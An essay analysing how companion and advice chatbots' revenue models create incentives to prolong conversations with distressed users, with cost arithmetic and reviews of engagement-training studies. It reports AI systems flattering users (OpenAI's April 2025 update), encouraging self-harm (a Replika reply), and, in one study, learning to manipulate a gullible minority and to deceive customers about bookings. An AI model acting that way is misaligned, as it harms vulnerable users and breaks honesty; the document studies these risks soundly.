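# How revenue models shape whether conversational AI behaves safely toward distressed users

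## Companion and advice chatbots, their distressed users and how they charge

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that a company sells as a continuing relationship, usually a friendship or romance. An advice chatbot is one that people consult about personal problems, which can include general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both attract distressed users, including people who are in crisis, mentally ill, grieving, severely lonely or dependent on the chatbot itself. The companies earn money from subscriptions, advertising, and charges per message, minute or session. A company's main source of revenue affects whether it gains or loses when a distressed person keeps talking.

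Seewa AI, a companion site that Noé Campo built alone in Paris and launched in March 2026, gives free users 10 messages a day and sells subscriptions for $12.49 or $24.99 a month. If someone has not replied for several days, an automated system sends an email that picks up their last conversation. Campo gave a sample to reporters for The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026): "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" The person may have stopped writing because work had improved or a friend was now listening, but Campo still loses income if they never subscribe or soon cancel.

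Seewa had nearly 400 users and about $100 a month in recurring revenue, so it is weak evidence by itself. But OpenAI has faced a similar conflict. In August 2025 it replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5, and users who had grown attached to the old model protested. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o to paying users, according to *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen (Claypool, 2026). Attachment to the model thus gave some customers a reason to subscribe. Two months later, the company added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests.

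### The products and their users

Counting companion chatbots requires a stricter definition than "sold as a relationship". *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) includes an app only if it has a persistent character with a recognizable identity, allows open-ended conversation and uses a generative model to write the replies. ChatGPT does not qualify because it has no such character. In October 2025 the researchers searched Apple's and Google's app stores and identified 489 apps that offered companions for emotional, social or romantic interaction. They then tried 30 of these on test phones; one app barely functioned. Of the rest, sixteen let users publish characters for others to talk to, which is close to interactive fiction. The other thirteen did not, and most of them centered on one or a few companions, often a "girlfriend" or "boyfriend".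 The researchers suspect that this second type draws out more sensitive disclosures, but they did not test this.

Estimates of the industry's size differ widely. The analytics firm Appfigures, which Claypool cites, found 337 companion apps earning revenue worldwide and projected a little over $120 million in revenue for 2025. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, put the 2024 revenue of the UK's companion sector alone at about £1.3 billion, more than ten times as much, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Websites may account for part of the gap, since Appfigures counts apps and UK users make between 46 and 91 million visits a month to 110 companion sites. But they seem unlikely to explain all of it, and neither figure should carry much weight.

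Most figures on users come from the companies. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reported in May 2025 that, by the companies' count, tens of millions of people use companions every month. Character.AI, the best-known companion app, claimed 20 million monthly users before its bankruptcy filing in October 2026, reported in PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship*. Claypool puts average daily use of Character.AI as high as 93 minutes. Use elsewhere looks lighter and very uneven. The developer of OpenCharacter, a smaller platform, told the Bureau that his average user spent about 30 minutes a day and the top 1% spent three to four hours. When the MIT Media Lab surveyed 404 regular companion users, only 15% logged on daily, and more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour.

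Advice chatbots reach far more people. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in total in its DevDay 2026 Recap of September 2026. Practical advice has become the largest category of ChatGPT requests, at 28.1%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, but that category is much wider than personal troubles. Surveys give more direct evidence of personal use. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that in any one wave 26% to 30% of them used chatbots for social purposes, including advice on life decisions. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for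 emotional support*, describes a Pew Research Center survey that found 12% of American teenagers using AI for emotional support or advice. OpenAI says that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% talk to it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

### How many users are distressed

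OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most direct estimates. Its initial analysis estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to roughly 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people, with some overlap between the groups. If the shares have held, the first two groups would each be 1.8 million people in an audience of 1.2 billion.

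Some of the users counted in OpenAI's estimates may not have been in distress. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improve. As in screening for a rare disease, a detector that catches most of the real cases will also raise false alarms, which can outnumber those cases. The estimates also seem likely to miss some distressed users, because OpenAI's three categories do not include ordinary grief or loneliness, and people who hide their distress from the chatbot are never counted. On a broad definition of distress, the true number is probably higher.

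Research by Replika, one of the oldest companion apps, found that its heavy users tended to be struggling with problems such as bipolar disorder, emotional trauma, terminal illness, divorce or the loss of a job, according to a Harvard case study that Claypool cites. Replika's executives and investors considered turning the product into a mental health app but decided against it. The founder, Eugenia Kuyda, cited the health and publicity risks of "catering to people on the edge", though such people were already among the app's most active users.

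Asking users their main reason for using a chatbot understates how much they turn to it for companionship and emotional support. For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% used terms like "friend" or "romantic partner" when describing their chatbot in their own words. In the chat logs that 237 of them donated, users sought emotional or social support in 80.3% of sessions. The gap is wide, though people who donate their logs may not be typical.

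Sometimes only the chatbot's operator has evidence of a user's distress. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot before her death but kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend.

### Benefit and harm

Chatbots tend to do well in experiments that last minutes or days. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), from Harvard Business School, people felt less lonely after short conversations, and the relief recurred over a week of daily use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant. Companions seem to relieve loneliness by making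 users feel heard.

The benefit becomes hard to find over several weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) detected no significant effect on people's social health after 21 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different voices and types of conversation for four weeks, and found that the assignment made no significant difference to loneliness or dependence. Participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end and saw less of other people. This does not establish that heavier use was the cause, because the experimenters did not assign the amount of use, and lonely people may simply talk more. In a 2026 experiment, daily texting with a random peer reduced loneliness over time but chatting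 with a supportive AI did not, according to *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026). The same review, however, describes a six-week study in which a wellness-oriented companion improved college students' well-being.

Over a year, emotional isolation and chatbot use seem to increase each other. Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated used chatbots more four months later, and that people who increased their use felt more isolated at the next survey. The second finding rests on a single survey question. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, low connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted lower connection. They call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

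In the study of 1,131 Character.AI users, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall, but using the app for companionship was associated with lower well-being (coefficient −0.48, 95% confidence interval −0.70 to −0.25). This second association was stronger among people who used the app intensively or disclosed a great deal. Users with fewer close contacts offline were more likely to use the app for companionship.

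A single survey cannot separate cause from selection, so for *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about twelve months later. Heavy engagement at the start had no direct link to well-being a year later, but it did predict continued heavy engagement, and people who were still heavily engaged reported less time with others in person and lower well-being. The study is better evidence that heavy engagement persists than that it does harm. The indirect effects are tiny, at −0.02 to −0.03 in standardized units, and some only just reach statistical significance. The researchers also measured later engagement, in-person contact and later well-being in the same survey, so they had to assume the order in which these changed.

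The paper also found that people who used the app intensively at the start were more likely to be using it a year later, with an odds ratio of 1.95. Neither companionship use nor self-disclosure predicted who would stay. This matters for revenue because it gives a company that wants to keep its customers reason to encourage intensive use, whatever brought them to the app.

### What counts as safe behavior

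Effects on well-being take a year to measure and are disputed even then, so it is more practical to define safety by what a tester can observe in the conversation and on the screen around it. A chatbot behaves safely toward a distressed user if it meets five conditions.

- It lets the person leave. The tester says goodbye and checks whether the reply accepts this or pleads, sulks or raises a new subject. Messages sent after the person has gone quiet count too.
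- It points to human help. California already requires part of this: an operator may not run a companion chatbot without a protocol on suicide and self-harm that includes referring users to crisis services, as a bill analysis by the California Assembly sets out.
- It does not feed self-harm or delusion. Researchers who read nearly 600 Reddit posts about Replika from 2017 to 2021 found one user who had asked whether to cut themselves with a razor, and the app had answered that they should.
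- It does not foster dependence. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to encourage contact with real people when a user says they prefer talking to AI, and it shows reminders to take breaks in long sessions.
- It does not sell to a person in crisis. While the signs of crisis last, the person sees no upgrade offer, no paywall in the middle of a conversation and no advertisement.

OpenAI's October 2025 account of its standards covers self-harm, delusion and emotional reliance in some detail but contains nothing about selling, the subject most directly tied to revenue.

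Outside testing matters because companies' own scores can look very good. OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 met its standards on emotional reliance in 97% of a set of deliberately hard conversations, up from 50% for the previous version. In August 2026 it launched a version for teenagers, promising stronger protections and more controls for parents in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) reports that testers then discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating explicitly on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alert reached the parents' accounts. The two tests measured different things, since a model can answer well while the alert system around it fails, but a distressed teenager needs both to work. The baseline is lower still among companion apps. When Brigham and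 colleagues typed "im depressed" into the apps they were examining, they saw no response from any app beyond the character's own reply.

### Four ways of charging

Companion app subscriptions tend to cost $10 to $20 a month, according to Scientific American's 2025 figures, though the more expensive of Seewa's two plans costs more. Apps that charge per message often use an in-app currency, such as coins, gems or credits, that users buy with money. This kind of spending has no built-in limit. Figueroa (2026), a legal scholar writing on advertising inside companion chats, mentions a wife who learned that her husband had spent $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend through in-app purchases.

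| Way of charging | What the company is paid for | Example and price |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Access for a month or a year, however much the customer talks | Seewa AI: $12.49 or $24.99 a month |
| Per message or in-app currency | Each message, image or extra | PolyBuzz sells in-app currency; one customer of a virtual girlfriend spent $10,000 on in-app purchases |
| Per minute or session | Time in conversation | A rate per minute, as on a paid telephone line, or a fee per session, as with a therapist |
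| Advertising | Users' attention, which advertisers buy | Free ChatGPT: no charge to the user |

Few apps use only one revenue model. Seewa combines a daily free allowance with two subscription plans, and it lets users design a custom character for free but requires payment to create it. HereHaven, another small site, offers unlimited free messages and charges for longer replies and for several simultaneous chats with the same character. Replika has reserved some relationship types, such as partner or spouse, for paying customers. PolyBuzz offers a steep discount on its in-app currency to users who link a credit card, and Linky AI gives currency to users who upload photos or state their height, weight and occupation. ChatGPT has both subscribers and free users who see advertisements. Two people in the same distress, typing the same words into the same app, can therefore be worth quite different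 amounts to the company, and one may cost it money.

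## What one more message is worth under each way of charging

A company's marginal profit is what it gains or loses when a user sends one more message and the chatbot replies:

*Marginal profit = ad revenue + price of the message − computing cost + (change in the chance that the customer stays × lifetime value) − expected cost of harm*

If the total is positive, the company earns more when the conversation continues, and if it is negative, the company saves money when the conversation ends. The sign shows the company's financial interest but not how its chatbot behaves, because a company can turn down a profit or fail to notice one.

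*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sum to work out when an AI search service should show ads. In its model, every reply costs money to compute, an ad brings in revenue if the user engages with it, and replies with or without ads affect whether the user stays and eventually subscribes. The service does best by showing an ad only when the ad earns more than an ad-free reply would be worth in the long run. The model has no charge per message and no cost of harm, and a reply cannot influence what the user asks next. A formula for distressed users needs both missing terms and must allow for replies that prompt further messages.

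### The terms of the formula

An extra message earns ad revenue only if it leads the user to see or click another ad. If the user pays for the message, it brings in its price minus any app store commission. With in-app currency, the money arrives when the user buys coins and the message comes later, so it is simplest to count the revenue when the user spends the coins. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the companion app Talkie, does this for consumable items in the accounts it prepared for its stock market listing.

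Computing cost is the cost of running the model to produce the reply. It excludes training and most salaries, which do not change with one more message. Running its models made up 93% of MiniMax's direct cost of providing its services in the first nine months of 2025. Most of the rest was commissions to app stores and other distributors.

The retention term is harder to estimate. It is the change that the extra messages cause in the customer's chance of staying, multiplied by lifetime value. It is zero for someone who would have renewed anyway, however long they talk. It can also be negative, if someone who was still typing at 3 a.m. feels worse the next day and cancels. But some evidence suggests that more use usually helps a company keep its customers. Across categories of subscription apps, 26% to 40% of people who cancel on purpose say they were not using the app enough, according to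 PPC Land's *AI apps earn 41% more per user but churn 30% faster*. Character.AI users who used the app intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it a year later.

Attachment can also keep a customer from leaving. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, describes users who were emotionally invested in a character while the company controlled access to it, its memory and its behavior. The researchers found this imbalance especially visible in subscriptions. One user copied old conversations into another account to continue with the same characters, but a copied log may not reproduce the character the user knew. A customer who leaves may therefore lose a relationship, which is not a risk in canceling a music service.

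The last term, the expected cost of harm, is the added probability that something goes badly wrong, multiplied by what the company would lose through damages, fines and harm to its reputation. This is a real expense for companion companies. Families have sued Character.AI, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it, as CBS News reported in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

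Under a subscription with no ads, one more message brings in no ad revenue and has a price of zero. The same is true within a session the customer has already paid for, until the conversation runs into a second session. A service funded only by ads earns ad revenue from the message, and one that charges only per message earns the price. Charging per minute works much like charging per message, since every message takes time to read and write. Every message also has a computing cost. The retention term and the cost of harm can arise under any of these arrangements, though either may be too small to matter for a particular user.

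### Current computing costs and ad prices

Companies rarely disclose what a reply costs them, but Character.AI's bankruptcy allows a rough estimate. The company spent $56.1 million on computing from January through August 2026, or about $7 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). A customer story by the chipmaker AMD puts the platform's traffic at more than a billion queries a day. Together, these figures imply a computing cost of about $0.0002 per query.

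The true cost per message is probably somewhat higher, because the platform may run several queries for one message. A billion queries a day would mean 50 for each of Character.AI's roughly 20 million users, including those who did not log on that day, which seems like a lot. But some of the $7 million may have gone to training, which would make the cost per message lower.

ChatGPT's replies probably cost more. Harvey (2026), in *ChatGPT's Free Ride Is Over*, puts the cost of an answer at about a third of a cent but gives no source. OpenAI's spending on computing offers a partial check. It is about $5 a year for each free user, according to a working paper by the marketing researchers Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, which Rijo (2026) describes in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*. If each answer costs a third of a cent, $5 buys 1,500 of them,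 or about four a day. That is believable for an average free user, so Harvey's estimate may be roughly right.

Ad prices are easier to find, though they vary. The price of an ad in ChatGPT fell to $25 per thousand views, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT ad CPMs drop to $25 as OpenAI races toward global auction*, compared with $10.33 on Google's display network, $7.63 on Instagram and $4.82 on Facebook. OpenAI later let advertisers pay per click instead, as it announced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*. Its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* recommends a starting bid of $3 to $5 a click. Osmundson (2026) found in *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers were paying $3 to $22 a click, but the largest account in Kaiser and Schulze's paper paid $1.72.

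These prices may not last. Kaiser and Schulze followed 1,898 online shops as OpenAI introduced ads in one country after another. In the United States, a visit from a paid ChatGPT ad brought a shop $0.89 in revenue, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. They calculate that a ChatGPT click would have to cost about $0.26 to give advertisers the return they get from Google. If advertisers reach the same conclusion, ChatGPT's ad revenue per message will fall unless OpenAI shows more ads or makes them more effective.

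At least one large companion app already gets most of its revenue from advertising. Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, brought in about $18.8 million in the first nine months of 2025, of which $11.2 million came from ads, $6.6 million from subscriptions and $1.0 million from in-app top-ups. MiniMax, the app's developer, records most of the ad revenue when a user views or clicks an ad.

### Forty more messages at 1 a.m.

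Suppose a distressed person has been talking to a chatbot since 11 p.m. and plans to stop at 1 a.m. Something in the last reply keeps them talking, and they send 40 more messages before going to bed. What the company gains from those messages depends on how it charges.

The answer depends on a few illustrative assumptions. Each reply costs $0.001 to compute, which is between the estimates for Character.AI and ChatGPT. An app with advertising shows 10 ads in the 40 messages at $20 per thousand views, a little below ChatGPT's price. An app that charges per message charges $0.05 for each one, and a paid session costs $5. A subscriber has a lifetime value of $60. For comparison, the median for high-priced subscription apps is $62.19 per paying customer after one year, according to RevenueCat's *State of Subscription Apps 2026*. That median doesn't subtract costs, but it also excludes anything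 customers pay after the first year.

The 40 replies cost $0.04 to compute in every case. Leaving aside the cost of harm, the results are as follows.

| Way of charging | Revenue from the 40 messages | Profit after computing cost | Computing cost per message at which the profit disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $0.20 | +$0.16 | $0.005 |
| Per message | $2.00 | +$1.96 | $0.05 |
| Subscription | $0 | −$0.04 | Always a loss |
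| Subscription, if the person becomes one percentage point likelier to stay | $0.60 expected | +$0.56 | $0.015 |
| Session already paid for | $0 | −$0.04 | Always a loss |
| Session already paid for, with an added 10% chance of another | $0.50 expected | +$0.46 | $0.0125 |

Charging per message earns 12 times as much as advertising, and the company has the money that night whether or not the person ever comes back. An app store's commission would reduce the $2.00, but the company would lose money only if the commission took nearly all of it.

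Advertising pays much less and is less certain to pay at all. At Facebook's price, the 10 ads would bring in about $0.05, leaving a profit of less than a cent. If computing also cost as much as it is estimated to cost for ChatGPT, the company would lose about $0.09. Ten ads in one night is also far more than ChatGPT shows an average user. Kaiser and Schulze estimate its ad revenue at about $1 per free user a year, which equals only 40 views at $25 per thousand. The result varies more when advertisers pay per click, because 40 messages usually bring no click, but a single click at $1.72 would bring in more than eight times as much as the 10 views.

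The distressed person may see no ads, because OpenAI restricts them around sensitive subjects such as health, according to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT starts limited advertising rollout in the US*. If the restriction works in this conversation, ad revenue falls to zero and the company takes a small loss on the 40 messages. But it can only work if the system recognizes the subject. A desperately lonely person might spend the whole night talking about a television series, and ads could still appear.

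The subscription estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed increase of one percentage point in the person's chance of staying, which is a guess. A much smaller increase would still cover the $0.04. With a lifetime value of $60, the 40 messages need to raise that chance by only one in 1,500. PPC Land reports a lower median for AI apps, $30.16 per payer in the first year, which would require an increase of about one in 750. An effect this small would be very hard to detect in one person, but a company with millions of subscribers could look for it by comparing groups.

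A flat fee therefore removes the direct reward for length but leaves a reward for attachment. The subscription company earns nothing extra from the 40 messages. It would do even better with a customer who felt just as attached after five messages and then went to sleep, and a customer who had forgotten about the subscription would cost nothing to serve. This gives the company some reason to have its chatbot accept a goodbye gracefully, as safe behavior requires. But it loses up to $60 if the person recovers, makes friends and cancels, so its interests conflict much more with the person's eventual need to do without the chatbot than with their need to sleep.

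Paid sessions work similarly over a shorter period. The company wants to finish each hour on time, but it gains if the person leaves feeling they need another hour soon. The $0.46 slightly overstates that gain because the next session also has computing costs.

### Computing costs and free tiers

Higher computing costs weaken the incentive to prolong conversations. In the example, an extra message stops being profitable under advertising when a reply costs half a cent, which is not far above the estimate for ChatGPT. The break-even cost is 1.5 cents for the subscription, counting its added retention, and 5 cents for the charge per message. The fortieth extra message may also cost more than the first, because the model has more earlier text to process as a conversation grows.

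Character.AI's spending on computing, by contrast, fell from $13.8 million a month in 2024 to $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million in 2026, partly because it moved to cheaper chips and adapted open-weight models instead of developing its own. AMD reports that one round of engineering halved the cost of each unit of text. Cheaper replies are good for users in most respects, but they also remove one of the few financial reasons to let a subscriber stop chatting. The effect of cheaper computing on advertising is less clear. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) finds in a theoretical model that it can lead a platform to show fewer ads, though total ad revenue may still rise because better replies make the remaining ads more valuable.

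Computing cost matters most for free users. By Kaiser and Schulze's figures, a free ChatGPT user brings in $1 a year and costs $5, so the average message loses money. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) supports the $1 figure, reporting ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and more than a billion weekly users. A company in this position would immediately save money if a distressed free user wrote less. Ji and colleagues report that when OpenAI introduced ads, it let free users turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages. This is what one would expect if the ads are meant to pay for messages.

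A company has two reasons to serve such users at a loss. They may become worth more, since OpenAI's projections for 2030 imply about $40 in ad revenue per free user, eight times the current computing cost. They may also subscribe. If a subscriber has a lifetime value of $60, then 40 free messages cover their cost by raising the chance of a subscription by one in 1,500, the same threshold as for retention.

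Seewa AI limits free users to 10 messages a day, so someone who wants to keep talking at 1 a.m. soon has to subscribe or stop. The limit caps the company's costs and prevents a 40-message night for anyone who won't pay, but it also means a distressed person gets a subscription offer mid-conversation, when they most want another reply.

### Investors who pay for growth

Investors can make a loss worthwhile for years by raising the lifetime value in the formula. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $1 billion in 2023, although its subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month. That valuation comes to $50 for each of the 20 million users it later had, close to the $60 assumed above for a paying subscriber. The comparison is crude, since the valuation and the user count come from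 different years and investors were also paying for technology and staff. But it suggests why a company might treat a free user's attachment as valuable long before that user pays anything.

MiniMax's accounts show the same willingness to lose money on users. In 2024 its consumer products, mostly Talkie, brought in $21.8 million and cost $23.6 million to provide. MiniMax spent another $84.9 million on promotion, nearly four times its consumer revenue. Investors may have had good reason to expect growth. PYMNTS reports that companion apps' mobile revenue reached $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, over 12 times its level three years earlier.

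The more worrying period may come when investors stop covering a company's losses. Character.AI introduced ads in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, while it was struggling to cover its costs. Unlike a flat subscription, both can add revenue that grows with use. Even so, its revenue from all sources peaked at $5.3 million a month, less than it spent on computing alone in an average month of 2026. A company short of money therefore has reason to switch to a way of charging that directly rewards long conversations, and its most attached users are the most likely to keep talking and paying after the change.

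### Liability

The cost of harm could outweigh all of these profits. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a death or serious injury costs a company $10 million in damages, legal fees and lost business. The 40 extra messages would then cancel the $0.16 from advertising if they raised the risk by about one in 60 million. The break-even increase is one in 18 million for the subscription with added retention and one in 5 million for the charge per message. Increases of this size seem quite possible when the person is already in crisis, though nobody can measure them for a single night. Talking for longer might also lower the risk, if the chatbot calms the person or gets them to call someone.

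Companies probably expect to pay much less than the full cost. Many harms never lead to a lawsuit, sometimes because only the operator's records show what the person was going through. A case can take years, while the company collects the charge for a message at once. And a company cannot lose more than it owns, so one close to bankruptcy has less to fear from a large verdict than a rich one. Character.AI said that legal costs contributed to its failure, but Koebler reports that the company also described the business as unsustainable even without them. The filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed do not address how the lawsuits against the company will be treated.

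Liability also makes distressed people less profitable as customers, which can hurt them in a different way. A company that fears a lawsuit might train its chatbot to recognize a crisis and help the person reach a human being. It might instead have the chatbot end the conversation at the first mention of suicide, which would be cheaper but could leave the person with no one to talk to. Which response liability encourages depends on what courts and regulators punish. If they hold a company responsible only for what its chatbot wrote, the company faces less legal risk when the chatbot stops replying.

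## How a revenue target reaches the chatbot's replies

A company's financial interest influences its chatbot's replies to distressed users through decisions that seem routine and are made before the conversation begins. Managers choose a measure they expect revenue to follow, such as daily users, messages sent or retention (the share of users who return after a set time). Engineers train new versions of the model, partly on user signals such as ratings. They then run an A/B test, randomly giving some users the new version and others the old one, and the company usually releases the version that scores better on the chosen measure.

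This process can produce manipulation that nobody intended. Suppose a chatbot replies to "good night" in slightly different ways across a million conversations, and people answer a hurt reply more often than a cheerful one. Training that favors replies people answer will make the hurt tone more common. The engineers may never read those conversations and see only that the new version scores better.

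### Chai's experiments

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, published an early example using models that are now long out of date. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, wanted longer conversations and better retention. They took their labels from users' behavior instead of paying people to judge replies. In the simplest scheme, a reply counted as engaging only if the user sent another message after it. They trained a small "reward model" to predict this label. The chatbot then wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the user saw only the one with the highest predicted score.

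A reward model trained on 12 million labeled replies made conversations about 51% longer. A separate 30-day test compared three reward models, each on its own group of new users. One predicted whether the user would write again, another predicted whether the user would keep the reply instead of pressing the button for a different one, and the third predicted whether both would happen.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
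|---|---|---|
| The user writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Training the reward model only on whether users wrote again gave the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. A company that sells subscriptions would release the third version, while one that charges per message and looks only at conversation length would release the first. Over a month, the third version might be the better choice for both companies. If people start as many conversations a day as before, its gains in length and retention together produce about 52% more messages on day 30, compared with 39% for the first version. But a company that is running out of money may choose a version before it has a month of data.

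*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's older chatbot Zo, found a similar tension between long sessions and return visits. The 10% of users with the longest sessions came back less often. This is only a correlation, and some of those users may have satisfied their curiosity in one long session.

Chai's experiments are good evidence that a company can train a chatbot to make conversations longer, but much weaker evidence that this harms users, because the researchers did not measure well-being or ask whether anyone had meant to stop earlier. The underlying chatbot was also small and often wrote poor replies, so some users may have stayed longer just because the reward model filtered out the worst replies.

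### Later training at Meta

Meta has since run a more elaborate version of this process on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where users can create AI characters and talk to them. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) say the goal is to improve the "breadth" of engagement, roughly how regularly people use the characters, and its "depth", how much they use them when they do. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta tested eight new versions for a week each. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

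The chatbot's main reward in training came from paid annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they found them. The researchers also built models to predict whether a user would write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, but used these only to help select training examples, not as a reward. One reason was that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common, so rewarding it directly could teach the chatbot to flatter.

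Optimizing too hard also backfired commercially. The reward model scored one version's replies above the previous version's an unusually high 70.7% of the time, but depth of engagement among real users fell by 2.9%. Meta then set a ceiling on such scores, which helps keep careless optimization from reducing engagement but does not protect users from engagement itself. Meta did screen its models for unsafe replies, but the main response metrics it tracked covered matters such as refusals, preachy language and emoji, and none measured dependence.

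Another Meta experiment complicates the idea that training on user feedback prolongs conversations. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the company's general assistant to earn more "love" reactions, the heart emoji users can attach to a reply. They chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them, with the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its tone became more cheerful, but it also used the word "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.72%, and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

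The chatbot said goodbye more because people often leave a heart when they are finishing a conversation, so replies that sound like endings get more hearts. Han and colleagues treated the extra goodbyes as a fault, and in some conversations they clearly were, because the chatbot kept saying goodbye to someone who was still typing. Yet one of the high-scoring replies in their examples, to a user having a bad day, dropped the closing question and offered a list of support resources, which may well be safer. Scores for helpfulness and safety both fell in the experiment. It suggests that the effect on a distressed person depends heavily on which signal the company picks, since rewarding continued conversation will probably produce more conversation, while rewarding warmth may not.

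### Manipulating only the users who reward it

An average can improve while a small group of users is worse off. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case with simulated users. They had a small, safety-trained model answer users played by another model, which approved or disapproved of each answer. They then retrained the small model on this feedback and repeated the cycle. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as abusing drugs, and some approved of replies that encouraged it.

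Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to give it to them and continued to behave properly with the other 98%. It could tell them apart because their descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, though the result also held when the descriptions implied neither. The trained model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety examples did little to stop the harmful behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations helped more, but in a separate travel-booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying outright that failed bookings had succeeded and started using subtler deception to talk customers out of traveling.

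The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn through training to identify a small group of users and treat them differently. But the researchers designed the simulated vulnerable users to approve of harmful behavior, and each therapy conversation lasted only one reply. The experiment therefore cannot show how many real people would reward such behavior, or whether a commercial chatbot has ever learned it. Meta's published engagement gains are averages, so they could not reveal whether a small group was affected differently.

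Distressed users may barely affect the overall result when a company tests a new version of its chatbot. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. At that rate, a test on 100,000 people would include about 150 of them. Even if the new version lost the approval of all 150, its overall approval would fall by at most 0.15 percentage points, so the company would have to look for these users specifically to notice the change.

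### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

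Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the users' positive response and later called this the wrong decision.

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important yardstick for the team that ran ChatGPT. Four employees told the reporters that users in a test preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going. This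 is close to a documented case of the whole process, from a usage measure through user signals and a favorable test to a release over internal objections, though it does not show that anyone wanted a manipulative chatbot.

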